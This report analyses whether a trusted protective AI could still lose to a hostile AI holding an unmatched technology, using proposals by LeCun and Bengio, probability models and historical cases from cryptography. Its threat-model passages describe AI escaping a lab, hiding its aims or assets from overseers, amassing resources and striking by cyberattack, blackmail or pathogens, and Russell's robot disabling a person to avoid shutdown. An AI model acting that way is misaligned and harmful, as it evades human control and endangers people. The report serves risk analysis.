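# Whether a protective AI can defeat a hostile AI that acquires technology the defender lacks

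## The idea of a protective AI and the argument that it could be outmatched

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do things people once thought required a mind, such as writing software, holding a conversation or planning. Many researchers expect some of these systems to surpass people at most intellectual work, and some of those researchers fear that such a system could do catastrophic harm. A common answer is that people would have powerful AI systems of their own and could use them to stop it.

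A *protective AI* is an AI system, or a group of systems, that trusted operators use to stop hostile AI and that does what they intend. A *hostile AI* is one that pursues catastrophic ends, whether its own or a malicious user's, and it need not hate anyone. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, pointed out that people who worry about advanced AI seldom have malevolence in mind. They expect a machine to wreck things people value while pursuing some other goal. In a 2019 Facebook exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button.

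Writers in this field often use the term "rogue AI", but they define it differently. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer (2025) reserves it for systems that operate outside human control and in ways neither developers nor users intended. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) uses it for any powerful AI attempting to carry out harmful goals, even when a human set those goals. Bengio's usage is closer to "hostile AI", since whether a human ordered an attack matters little to someone trying to stop it.

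It is hard to know whether anyone can build a protective AI that deserves its operators' trust. Bengio admits that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that are guaranteed to be safe. When the neuroscientist Tony Zador suggested in the 2019 exchange that people might build "protector robots", at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against, Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and could themselves turn out to have the wrong goals. This report assumes that someone has solved this problem and the protector is trustworthy. That is a large assumption, but it isolates the question of whether a trustworthy protector could still lose because it lacked ability, knowledge or time, which making it more trustworthy would not fix. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay that makes the same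 assumption, is uncertain which side would prevail, and warns that an existential threat could remain even after a technical solution to alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

### LeCun's specialised machine

The best-known version of the idea comes from a short comment that Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, posted there in February 2016, between mock computer tags marking it as not really serious. In the comment, which Muehlhauser reproduces, LeCun called an AI takeover extremely unlikely because it would take a string of stupid engineering mistakes, but he offered some reassurance to the worried. He said engineers were already good at building machines with superhuman skill in narrow domains, such as a thirty-dollar toy that can beat its owner at chess, but could not build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that is competent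 across domains. If somebody did build a malevolent AGI, he proposed building a narrow AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI".

LeCun assumed that both machines have the same computational resources. He argued that the narrow AI can devote all its power to a single goal, while the AGI must spend some of its own on taking over the world. For example, if each side has 100 units of computing and the AGI puts 60 into conquest, it has 40 left to guard itself against an opponent spending 100. LeCun concluded, "Checkmate". Muehlhauser assumed that the joke label applied to this scheme and did not answer it.

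LeCun returned to the idea three years later without the label. *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), an article written with Zador for *Scientific American* that September, argued that a machine that never had to evolve would have no impulse to dominate. In the Facebook exchange with Russell and Bengio that followed, the last of LeCun's five numbered replies to Russell put the case for the specialised machine more strongly. It "will win every time", given similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". LeCun also compared defensive AI systems with police rather than an army, because their jurisdiction would cover AI systems and never human beings. When Bengio wondered whether some future AI might foil every attempt to give it harmless objectives, LeCun replied that people who could build such a system could also build equally powerful systems to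 set those objectives. These arguments all assume that people can match anything dangerous they can build with something protective.

The argument from divided effort has real force, because a would-be conqueror has more to do than a machine that only hunts conquerors. But it works only if 100 units of effort reliably beat 40. That is often true in a contest of attrition, but when the outcome depends on a discovery, a side with 40 units and the right idea may beat a side with 100 units that lacks it. Equal computing power also doesn't ensure equal capability, since two machines can differ enormously in what they get out of identical hardware.

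The argument from specialisation is weaker. Chess has fixed rules, a visible board and one opponent. A narrow machine built to destroy an AGI would need a broad set of skills. It would have to find copies of the AGI in unknown places, break into computers, anticipate deception and perhaps recognise a weapon nobody had seen before. Vermeer discusses a similar present-day proposal, a "hunter/killer AI" that would seek out a rogue system across the world's networks, and judges it speculative because its effectiveness against a sophisticated opponent is uncertain and its makers might lose control of it too.

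LeCun's contest also casts the protective AI as the attacker and the hostile AI as the defender. The result therefore depends in part on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning the resources needed to carry out an attack compared with those needed to defeat it. Where attack is easy, the protective AI can defeat the hostile AI more easily, but the hostile AI can also harm everybody else more easily, and it need not survive for long if it strikes humanity first. In the 2016 version, people build the protective AI only after somebody has built the AGI, which gives the hostile side a head start that the equal-resources condition leaves out.

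### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, takes the danger far more seriously than LeCun does, but he also proposes a kind of protective AI. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* argues that regulation could make rogue AI much less likely, but that some jurisdictions will have weak rules, some companies and armies will skimp on safety, and some criminals will ignore the law. Humanity therefore needs what Bengio calls a Plan B. Since the enemy may be smarter than people, it seems logical to get help that is smarter than people too.

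Bengio proposes many defenders, rather than the single protective machine LeCun imagined. A group of democracies would fund a network of independent non-profit laboratories whose sole mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and might pool their computing. The laboratories would share their advances only with each other, and their rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, by accident or by design, that system would "face several good AIs of at least equal capability". If that laboratory had instead been working alone and well ahead of the others, its rogue AI might have become the single dominant power on the planet.

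Under the plan, laboratories in the network share their advances with one another, so if a rogue AI comes from inside the network, the other laboratories already have the knowledge that went into it. They keep those advances secret to guard against a rogue AI from outside. Bengio expects outsiders to work from the latest published research, so defenders who hold unpublished advances should be ahead. That expectation is reasonable but not certain, because an outside group might make an unpublished advance of its own, and nobody in the network would know.

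In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a set of imagined questions and answers also from 2023, Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help to counter a rogue one. Bengio's greatest worry in the same answer is that someone finds an improvement in the underlying algorithm, applies it at the scale of computing and data already in use, and gets a major jump in intelligence, far above people or every other AI system. The handlers of that system would have "something like dynamite in their hands". Such a jump would not break LeCun's condition, since the two sides may still have equal computing, but they would no longer have the comparable intelligence that Bengio's defence depends on. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bengio accepts that AI could help to defend against AI but would not trust it alone as a "silver bullet".

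### The objection, step by step

The worry about a sudden jump belongs to a more general objection. A hostile AI might come to hold an *unmatched technology*, one that it can use and that the other side can neither use nor counter at that time. Writers usually state parts of the objection and leave the rest implicit. In full it has five premises:

1. Some technologies that could decide a conflict remain undiscovered.
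2. A hostile AI may reach one of them first.
3. It can use that technology before the defender catches up.
4. No defence already in place stops the attack.
5. Nobody stopped the hostile AI earlier.

If all five hold in a given case, the protective AI loses that case, however trustworthy it is.

Premise 1 is a claim about the world, and its truth does not depend on whether AI exists. It fails only at *technological maturity*, a state in which somebody has already found nearly every feasible technology, or if everything still to be found is too weak to matter. To "decide a conflict" means to confer a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Michael Nielsen (2025) has argued that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, is less that it might escape control than that it would confer raw power and lower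 the barriers to making dangerous technologies. Nielsen adds that many people find a runaway machine implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole risk. If Nielsen is right, premise 1 matters just as much when the hostile AI is an obedient tool in the wrong hands. Bengio's FAQ also lists research and development of novel technologies among the skills that would make a superhuman AI a threat to humanity.

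Premise 2 requires only that a hostile AI may discover a technology before the defender does. It could do so through greater ability or luck, and how likely either is depends on how many parties are searching and how well. A defender with more machines and laboratories will usually have the better chance, but the hostile AI could still discover something first.

Premise 3 is about time. The *lead time* is how long one side holds a technology before the other has it too. *The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligence or several, builds its models around three quantities: how long an AI attacker takes to develop an attack, how long the defender takes to develop its defence, and how far the defender lags behind. If the attack takes *a* weeks, the defence takes *d* weeks, and the defender starts *l* weeks after the attacker, the defence is ready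 first when *l* + *d* is less than *a*. For example, if the attack takes ten weeks and the defence takes six, a defender that starts three weeks after the attacker finishes a week before the attack is ready, but one that starts five weeks after finishes a week too late.

A late defender may still succeed, because a weapon takes time to cause harm. The *response window* is the time between the first sign of a new weapon and the point at which resistance is useless. A defender that knows nothing until the weapon appears must fit all of its *d* weeks inside that window. The window might be long for a slow campaign of sabotage, but a defence against something that kills or disables within hours would have to exist beforehand.

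Seth Herd, who wrote *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, has explained why a hostile superintelligence might leave no useful window at all. Herd was commenting on an essay about deterrence, which argued that attackers hold back when they expect to be detected and punished. Herd replied that this assumes victims survive the attack, that they can punish the attacker, and that rivals can monitor a finite playing field. A superintelligence could undermine all three assumptions. It might move some of its assets underground or into space, out of its rivals' sight, let them multiply there, and attack as soon as it had a novel weapon or strategy. Retaliation would matter less to a more vicious system or controller, so long as some backup survived. Herd offers this as a possibility and gives no probability. It supports premise 3 by showing that an attacker with a temporary lead has a reason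 to use it before it runs out.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook. A new weapon to which the defender has no specific answer may still fail against a *general defence*, one that works against many weapons, including some nobody has foreseen. Deep shelters and scattered stores of food are examples. Bengio doubts that present protections would be enough, because societies developed them against human attackers and it is unclear how well they would hold against a stronger intelligence. Cybersecurity, for instance, developed to counter single pieces of carefully crafted code, and an AI might launch a vast variety of them at once. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* holds that the defender can lose by leaving just one domain undefended, if victory there suffices for takeover.

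Premise 5 addresses the defender's remaining option, *pre-emption*, which means acting against a hostile AI or its makers before it attacks. A new technology does not help the hostile AI if somebody has already shut it down, seized its computers or arrested the people behind it. But a defender may fail to pre-empt an attack because it does not notice the threat, because it misjudges it, or because the law does not allow a trusted system to act on suspicion.

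Some of the five premises are in tension. Inventing, testing and mass-producing a weapon takes time and materials, and every additional month gives the defender another chance to notice. So the more ambitious the technology in premise 1, the harder premise 5 is to satisfy. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes two threat scenarios that show this trade-off. In one, an AI hides its aims for a long period while it works its way into the economy and gathers factories and robots, and only then strikes, perhaps with unconventional weapons. In the other, an AI that may have just escaped from its laboratory attempts a "blitz" with the means already available: mass cyberattacks on infrastructure, blackmail and the synthesis of known pathogens. The blitz leaves the defender little time, but it uses methods that people already know about and can prepare for. An undiscovered technology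 fits the slow scenario better, and that scenario gives the defender the most opportunity to intervene. An AI that could do its research quickly and out of sight would avoid this trade-off, and Herd describes an AI of that kind.

### A lead in intelligence and a lead in one technology

Bengio's jump and Herd's novel weapon could each leave the defender helpless, but they are different kinds of advantage. Bengio's jump is a lead in general intelligence, which makes one system better at nearly everything, including research. Herd's weapon gives one side a single technology that the other lacks, and the two may otherwise be equals.

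An AI with a general lead over the defender can keep producing new advantages. If the defender finds an answer to one weapon, the smarter system can turn to another, and it is likely to be first each time. The defender has to close the gap itself by copying or rediscovering the improvement that caused it, which is why Bengio's laboratories are to share their progress. A lead in one technology ends once the defender gets the same technology or a counter to it, but even a system with no general lead can have one. LeCun observes that a virus is "infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you", and finds this reassuring because it means that people need not outthink a machine to destroy it. Bengio observes that even a virus could destroy humanity, and concludes that an AI need not surpass people on every front to be a catastrophe. Both are right, and it follows that a protective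 AI can be more intelligent than its enemy and still lose if the enemy has the right weapon.

Matching the hostile side's computing power would address neither kind of lead. Matching its intelligence would address Bengio's jump but not the lucky discovery, because two equally able researchers do not make the same discoveries on the same day. To remove a lead in one technology, the defender would need to match the hostile side's knowledge item by item, and it cannot check whether it has done so. Tests of ability might reveal that a known system has become much more capable, but they would not show that an unknown system had found out how to make something.

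Each kind of lead can also help produce the other. A smarter system discovers more technologies, and a technology that made computing far cheaper would soon let its owner build a smarter system. A hostile AI might therefore turn one lucky discovery into a general lead if nobody stopped it first.

### Two conclusions that need different evidence

People draw two conclusions from the objection: that defence is not certain to win, and that defence will probably lose. They often move from the first to the second without saying so. Both conclusions rest on all five premises, but the second needs much stronger versions of them.

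The modest conclusion requires only that the premises could all be true together, even if that is unlikely. There might be an undiscovered weapon, a hostile AI might find it first and use it in time, and existing defences and earlier efforts to stop the AI might both fail. It isn't enough for each premise to be possible separately. If the only weapons a hostile AI could find quickly are ones a defender would find just as quickly, for example, premises 2 and 3 are each possible but can't both be true. Still, anyone who claims that the protective AI will always win must rule out every case in which all the premises hold, and that is hard to do.

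For the bold conclusion one has to multiply. Write *p*₁ for the probability of premise 1, *p*₂ for the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on, each premise taking the earlier ones as given. The probability that the defender loses in this way is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If every factor is 0.8, *P* is about 0.33, so the defender probably avoids this fate even though each premise looks likely individually. For *P* to exceed one half, the factors must average about 0.87. If there is only one decisive technology to find and the two sides are equally likely to find it first, *p*₂ is one half, so *P* cannot exceed one half and the bold conclusion fails, whatever the other factors are. Those who think defence will probably lose therefore need some reason, beyond the possibility of bad luck, to expect the hostile side to be ahead, or to expect many decisive technologies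 or many hostile AIs.

A small risk from each hostile AI is tolerable only if there are few of them, because the risks accumulate. If each had a one per cent chance of success, and the chances were independent, the odds that at least one of 69 would succeed would be about even. In practice the chances would probably not be independent, since a defender that survives one attack learns from it, but the total risk would still grow with each new attacker.

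Bengio's FAQ contains a calculation of the same kind. It asks experts for four probabilities: that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford (*P*A); that someone will then deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal (*P*B); that someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (*P*C); and that existing defensive measures will protect humanity if either of those things happens (*P*D). The approximate risk of catastrophe is

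*P*A × (1 − (1 − *P*B) × (1 − *P*C)) × (1 − *P*D).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of dangerous instruction occurs, if they are independent. With illustrative values of one half each for *P*A, *P*B and *P*C, and 0.9 for *P*D, defence usually works, but the risk is still 0.0375, or about one chance in 27. Premise 4 corresponds roughly to the failure of *P*D, which a protective AI is meant to raise. Raising *P*D to 0.99 cuts the risk tenfold, but the risk does not reach zero until *P*D reaches one.

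The modest conclusion is only that nothing is certain, and whether that matters depends on the stakes. Bengio holds that even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe is unacceptable. He suggested in 2019 that the debaters disagreed partly because LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting AI's goals right and Russell was not. Likewise, someone who would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that a protective AI fails can grant the whole objection and still rely on one, but anyone who would not accept it already has a reason to want other safeguards as well.

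Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, makes a case for something closer to the bold conclusion, but mostly on other grounds. He argues that powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, for reasons that include an imbalance between offence and defence, people's reluctance to trust even good AGIs, and limited resources. None of these reasons requires an undiscovered technology, so a protective AI could be likely to lose even if technologies it could not match were rare.

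### What would count as defeating a hostile AI

"Winning" has been vague so far, and whether a protective AI can win can depend on what the word means. At least three outcomes might count as defeating a hostile AI.

*Destroying* it means that no working copy remains anywhere. LeCun's narrow machine was meant to do this. The standard is hard to meet with software, which anyone can copy easily, and Bengio lists copying and self-replication among the reasons why unplugging a dangerous AI might fail. The defender would also have trouble knowing that it had succeeded, because a single dormant copy would be hard to detect.

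*Containing* the hostile AI means that copies may persist but cannot gather resources, spread or act on a scale that threatens many people. Police similarly limit crime without abolishing it. Vermeer draws similar distinctions among the emergency measures in the RAND study, which aim to hinder a rogue AI's actions, stop or slow its spread, or eradicate it. Containment is less demanding on any given day than destruction, but the defender must keep it up indefinitely. A contained AI that can still think can still do research, so premise 2 remains open while containment lasts.

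*Surviving* a hostile AI means that it attacks, perhaps with a weapon nobody can stop, and enough people and institutions remain to carry on and rebuild, even if the defender loses every engagement. Trying to destroy the AI can also make survival harder. One of Vermeer's options is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics on which the AI runs. The pulse would also damage human power grids and communications, and if the AI survived on shielded machines or was restored from backups, people would have to keep fighting it with damaged infrastructure.

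The meaning of premise 4 depends on which of these outcomes counts as victory. If victory means destroying the hostile AI, "no defence stops the attack" is easy to satisfy, because one surviving copy denies the defender its win. If victory means survival, the premise requires an undiscovered weapon that could overcome every shelter, reserve and remote settlement before anyone could adapt, and far fewer weapons could do that.

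## Whether a hostile AI would make the discovery first

Under any definition of victory, an uninvented weapon threatens a protective AI only if the hostile AI discovers it first. Premise 2, that this may happen, is plainly true because nobody can control when discoveries occur. How often it would happen is harder to judge and depends on why the defender would lack the technology.

A hostile AI might make the discovery first because the defender was unlucky, which is less likely if the defender has more computers and makes more attempts. Alternatively, the defender might be less capable than the hostile AI, in which case it might be unable to develop some technologies at all.

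A more capable defender can also miss a discovery by looking in the wrong place. A laboratory that spends all its effort on vaccines and software security will learn little about an obscure branch of materials science. Its operators may also refuse to allow some research. For example, they have good reasons not to design a new pathogen merely to learn how to stop it, since the design could leak and the law may forbid the work. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that a defensive AI that obeys its operators effectively has to stay within the law in its operations, because the operators would be liable if it did not. The same constraint would apply to its research, but not to a hostile AI's. Extra computing power would not overcome the operators' refusal, and if they allowed the research, they would be creating the dangerous technology themselves.

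### An illustrative model of the race

A simple model shows how these causes affect the risk. The numbers in it are illustrations, since nobody has measured them.

Take one technology that could decide a conflict. Suppose the defender finds it at an average rate of *a* per year and the hostile AI at a rate of *b* per year, so that the defender working alone would wait 1/*a* years on average. Suppose also that the hostile AI needs *T* years after its discovery to turn the technology into victory, and that the defender is safe if it makes the same discovery within that time. The chance that the hostile AI is first is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The chance that the defender then finds nothing for a further *T* years is exp(−*aT*). The probability that the hostile AI is first and still alone when it is ready is therefore

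*P* = *b*/(*a* + *b*) × exp(−*aT*).

The first factor corresponds to *p*₂ in the earlier product of five premises, and the second to *p*₃.

Suppose the defender is ten times as fast as the hostile AI, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, and *T* is half a year. The hostile AI then makes the discovery first about 9 per cent of the time and remains the only one with the technology for long enough in about 61 per cent of those cases, so *P* is about 5.5 per cent. If there are ten such technologies and the races are independent, the chance that the hostile AI succeeds in at least one is 1 − (1 − *P*)¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. A defender that is ten times as fast in every race may therefore have only about a 57 per cent chance of getting through all ten. If *T* is two years, *P* falls to 1.2 per cent and the hostile AI's chance of succeeding at least once falls to 12 per cent.

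| Case | *a* | *b* | *T* (years) | One technology | Ten independent technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5% | 43% |
| Slower route to victory | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.2% | 12% |
| Defender searches twice as fast | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 16% |
| Ten hostile AIs search separately | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 30% | 97% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
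| Both sides search ten times slower | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 8.6% | 60% |
| Both sides slower, slower route to victory | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 | 7.4% | 54% |

Doubling the defender's rate of discovery cuts the risk from one technology by about two thirds, because the defender makes the discovery first more often and catches up sooner when it doesn't. Speeding up both sides equally also helps the defender a great deal, provided *T*, the time needed to build and deploy a weapon, stays the same. The hostile AI comes first as often as before, but its lead lasts weeks instead of a year. If AI shortened *T* by the same factor, that benefit would vanish.

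The figures in the last column depend heavily on the assumption that the races are independent. If a single insight unlocked all ten technologies, there would be only one race, and the chance of at least one failure would be 5.5 per cent, not 43 per cent. The average number of failures would still be 0.55, but any failure would leave the defender without all ten technologies at once. Some dependence of this kind is likely. For instance, if the operators have overestimated their system's ability, they have probably overestimated it for every technology.

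The number of technologies matters as much, and it is unknown. In the starting case, 13 technologies are enough to make at least one failure more likely than not. If *T* is two years, it takes 56. Only technologies that could decide a conflict count, so the number could be anywhere from zero to hundreds. If it is zero, premise 1 is false and the race does not matter.

The model also gives the defender the same rate for every technology, which hides the risk from technologies the defender neglects. If the operators refuse to study one of the ten, *a* is zero for that technology, and the formula gives a probability of 1 that the hostile AI discovers it first, however slowly it works, because it has no rival and unlimited time. If *b* is 0.1 and somebody shuts the hostile AI down after a year, the chance that it has made the discovery is about 10 per cent. Even so, one neglected technology can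 add more risk than several that the defender pursues energetically.

Two further simplifications bias the model in opposite directions. Its constant rates ignore that discoveries build on earlier ones. Once the groundwork exists, both sides may reach the next step at about the same time, which would make leads shorter than the model implies. The model also treats discovering a weapon as equivalent to being able to defend against it, which overstates the defender's chances.

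### Why the best-equipped developers usually come first

The main reply to premise 2 is that *a* will be much larger than *b* because the defenders will own most of the computers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) developed the reasoning behind this reply. It began by noting that training a program to recognise images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This raises the worry that cheap training will soon give everybody access to dangerous systems.

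Pilz and colleagues separated two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year. The same improvement causes both, so whatever lets a small group reach last year's best level also lets the richest developers move beyond it. If a dangerous capability appears once performance crosses some threshold, the developer with the largest budget gets it first, a company with a mid-sized budget later and a lone individual last. By the time the individual gets it, the leader has had it for a while and has probably gained others.

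The leader can use the interval to prepare, for example by searching common software for flaws and repairing them before weaker systems can exploit them. In the model, a defender that searches for two years at *a* = 1 before the hostile AI begins has about an 86 per cent chance of finding a given technology in that time. In the starting case, this head start reduces the risk from one technology from 5.5 per cent to about 0.7, and the risk from ten from 43 per cent to about 7. However, the defender has to spend those two years looking for the right things. Pilz and colleagues' argument concerns the abilities of AI systems, and a system able to invent a technology may not have invented it.

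The argument also assumes that the dangerous system belongs to a developer with fewer resources than the leader. Pilz and colleagues list evading human control among the capabilities that the largest developers will probably encounter first. If so, the first hostile AI might be the leader's own newest model, and it would have the head start. Bengio's network of laboratories is meant to handle this case by keeping several trusted systems near the same level of capability.

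A performance ceiling can also limit the leader's advantage. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a larger budget now brings almost no improvement. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, a leader that reaches it stops improving while others continue to close the gap. The leader could still run more copies of its system at once, which raises *a* for any search that many copies can share but helps less if the search depends on one unusual idea.

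Developers can also lose their lead for more ordinary reasons. They may not notice everything their own models can do, and may learn of a dangerous ability only after outsiders have access to it. Some developers release their models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Thieves may steal parameters that other developers keep private, and so get a model without investing in its development.

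### Breakthroughs that need little computing power

Having the most computing power does not protect a defender against a discovery that requires very little of it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ computing operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon, although they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models.

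Improvements to AI itself may also take little computing to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two prominent open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the original researchers had used. Limiting researchers to the computing that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to eight H100 chips, which large developers buy by the thousand. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, came out of experiments on one machine with eight older chips.

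Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in successful papers. Including failed attempts and the earlier research each paper built on would raise the total computing used. The data also leave out the closed laboratories where much of the leading work happens, and the computing used for a typical innovation was growing about two and a half times a year. But researchers under a strict limit on computing would probably have used less, so the amount needed could be lower than the amount they used.

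A discovery that takes little computing to make does not necessarily give a developer with little computing much of a lead. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared small Transformers with LSTMs, the older type of language model that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The team then extrapolated to the amounts of computing used for training in 2023. They attributed 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between model size and amount of data. Both innovations help more at larger scale, so the team concluded that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computers more than those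 with small ones. Their own models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes they tested.

One study estimates the resources needed to find an idea, and the other estimates how much the idea benefits whoever has it. The Transformer took few resources to find and gave the most benefit to those with the most computers. The kind of algorithmic jump that Bengio fears could therefore start with a small group, but the group would need a lot of hardware to turn it into a large general lead. A hostile AI inside a leading company, or in control of a stolen data centre, would have that hardware. Neither study measured what it takes to invent a weapon.

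The rate at which the computing needed for a given capability falls gives a rough idea of how long the leaders stay ahead. Barnett cites an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches the leader's present level in about two years, and one with a thousandth of it in about six. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, they would take one year and three years. These figures rest on the assumption that everyone learns of the same improvements and benefits equally, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small developers benefit less. Leading companies have also become secretive. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 and published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy lengthens the lead over outsiders, but because of it a trusted laboratory may not know what a rival company's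 system can do.

On this evidence, a hostile AI with little hardware is unlikely to overtake a well-funded protective AI in general ability. The evidence is much less informative about a single lucky discovery, or about a hostile AI that starts out among the most capable systems.

### How often two searchers find the same thing

The model treats discovery as a matter of chance, but one tradition in the study of science holds that discoveries come when the time is ripe, whoever is looking. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) put the idea most boldly in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, hypothesizing that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", which several people make independently, and that "singletons", made only once, are what need explaining. *Classics in Historiography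 of Science* recounts one of Merton's examples, Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. The theory itself seems to be a multiple, since Merton (1963) noted that historians, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly pointed to multiple discovery over a century and a half.

If Merton was right, a hostile AI could not keep a technology to itself forever. But premises 2 and 3 depend on when each side makes the discovery, and a defender that makes it five years after the hostile AI may already have lost the war.

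Counts of independent discoveries are more informative than famous examples, which show only that they happen. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to count them. In Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Since respondents were on average perhaps halfway through their projects, Clancy takes this to imply a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. Hill and Stein found that 2.9 per cent of protein structures in a large database had independent discoverers. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, probably nobody will do so within twenty years.

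More people look for important ideas. In the protein data, the most popular target drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, which leaves only a 12 per cent chance that nobody finds it in twenty years. Others are more likely to miss a discovery whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for it. An unforeseen weapon could easily be such a discovery.

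Even 10 per cent a year is far slower than the model's starting case, in which the defender has a 63 per cent chance of finding the technology within one year. The last two rows of the table use a rate close to Clancy's figure for important ideas, and at that rate a delay of two years hardly helps, since the risk over ten technologies is still 54 per cent. The comparison is rough because these rates describe human scientists, who usually drop a problem once somebody else has published the answer, and because a protective AI running thousands of copies could be much faster. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the defender will independently make the same discovery within months without a deliberate effort.

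Secrecy also leads rivals to work on different subjects. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, which cut scientists off from their colleagues on the other side. The share of references that went to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research subjects became less alike each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. After it, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had gone unsolved for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians had the ability to do this work but had been searching elsewhere. A protective AI and a hostile AI that hide their work from each other would be in a similar position.

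### Two secret leads in cryptography

Cryptography is a closer comparison because cryptographers have a strong motive to keep their discoveries secret, and historical records sometimes show how long they succeeded. AI systems now make discoveries in the field too, as an internal Anthropic model did in lattice cryptography in 2026.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps another that decrypts it. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he had assumed, like everyone else, that this was impossible. Then he found a wartime report on a telephone system in which the recipient hid the speaker's voice by adding noise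 to the line and subtracted it afterwards. Because the recipient took part in the encryption, the two parties needed no shared secret. Ellis proved in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. A colleague, Clifford Cocks, found a practical version in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson devised another method in January 1974.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman announced the idea in 1976 without knowing any of this. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA algorithm, which is essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and almost three and a half years ahead on the best-known way of carrying it out. It made no public claim until 1997, according to the US government profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

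The second case lasted longer. In the early 1970s an IBM team designed a cipher that became an American national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of two messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. The secret key affects both messages alike, so at each stage it cancels out of the difference between the inputs to the cipher's scrambling tables. Some differences then pass through the tables in predictable ways more often than they would by chance. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can work out the key.

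The IBM team chose its tables to weaken those patterns. One rule kept any particular change in the input from producing the same change in the output more than a quarter of the time. After discussions with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, IBM kept its reasons secret to avoid revealing the attack. Outside researchers began to find parts of the technique in 1988 and published it around 1990, about sixteen years after IBM knew it. Against DES, their best version needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible to obtain. The technique was more effective against FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and researchers used it against two versions of that cipher.

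Outsiders found the secrets in both episodes, which supports Merton, but the leads lasted for years, longer than either value of *T* in the table. Averaging their lengths would be a mistake. We know of these leads because people eventually disclosed them, and there may be others that nobody has rediscovered or admitted to, as well as many brief ones that historians never noticed.

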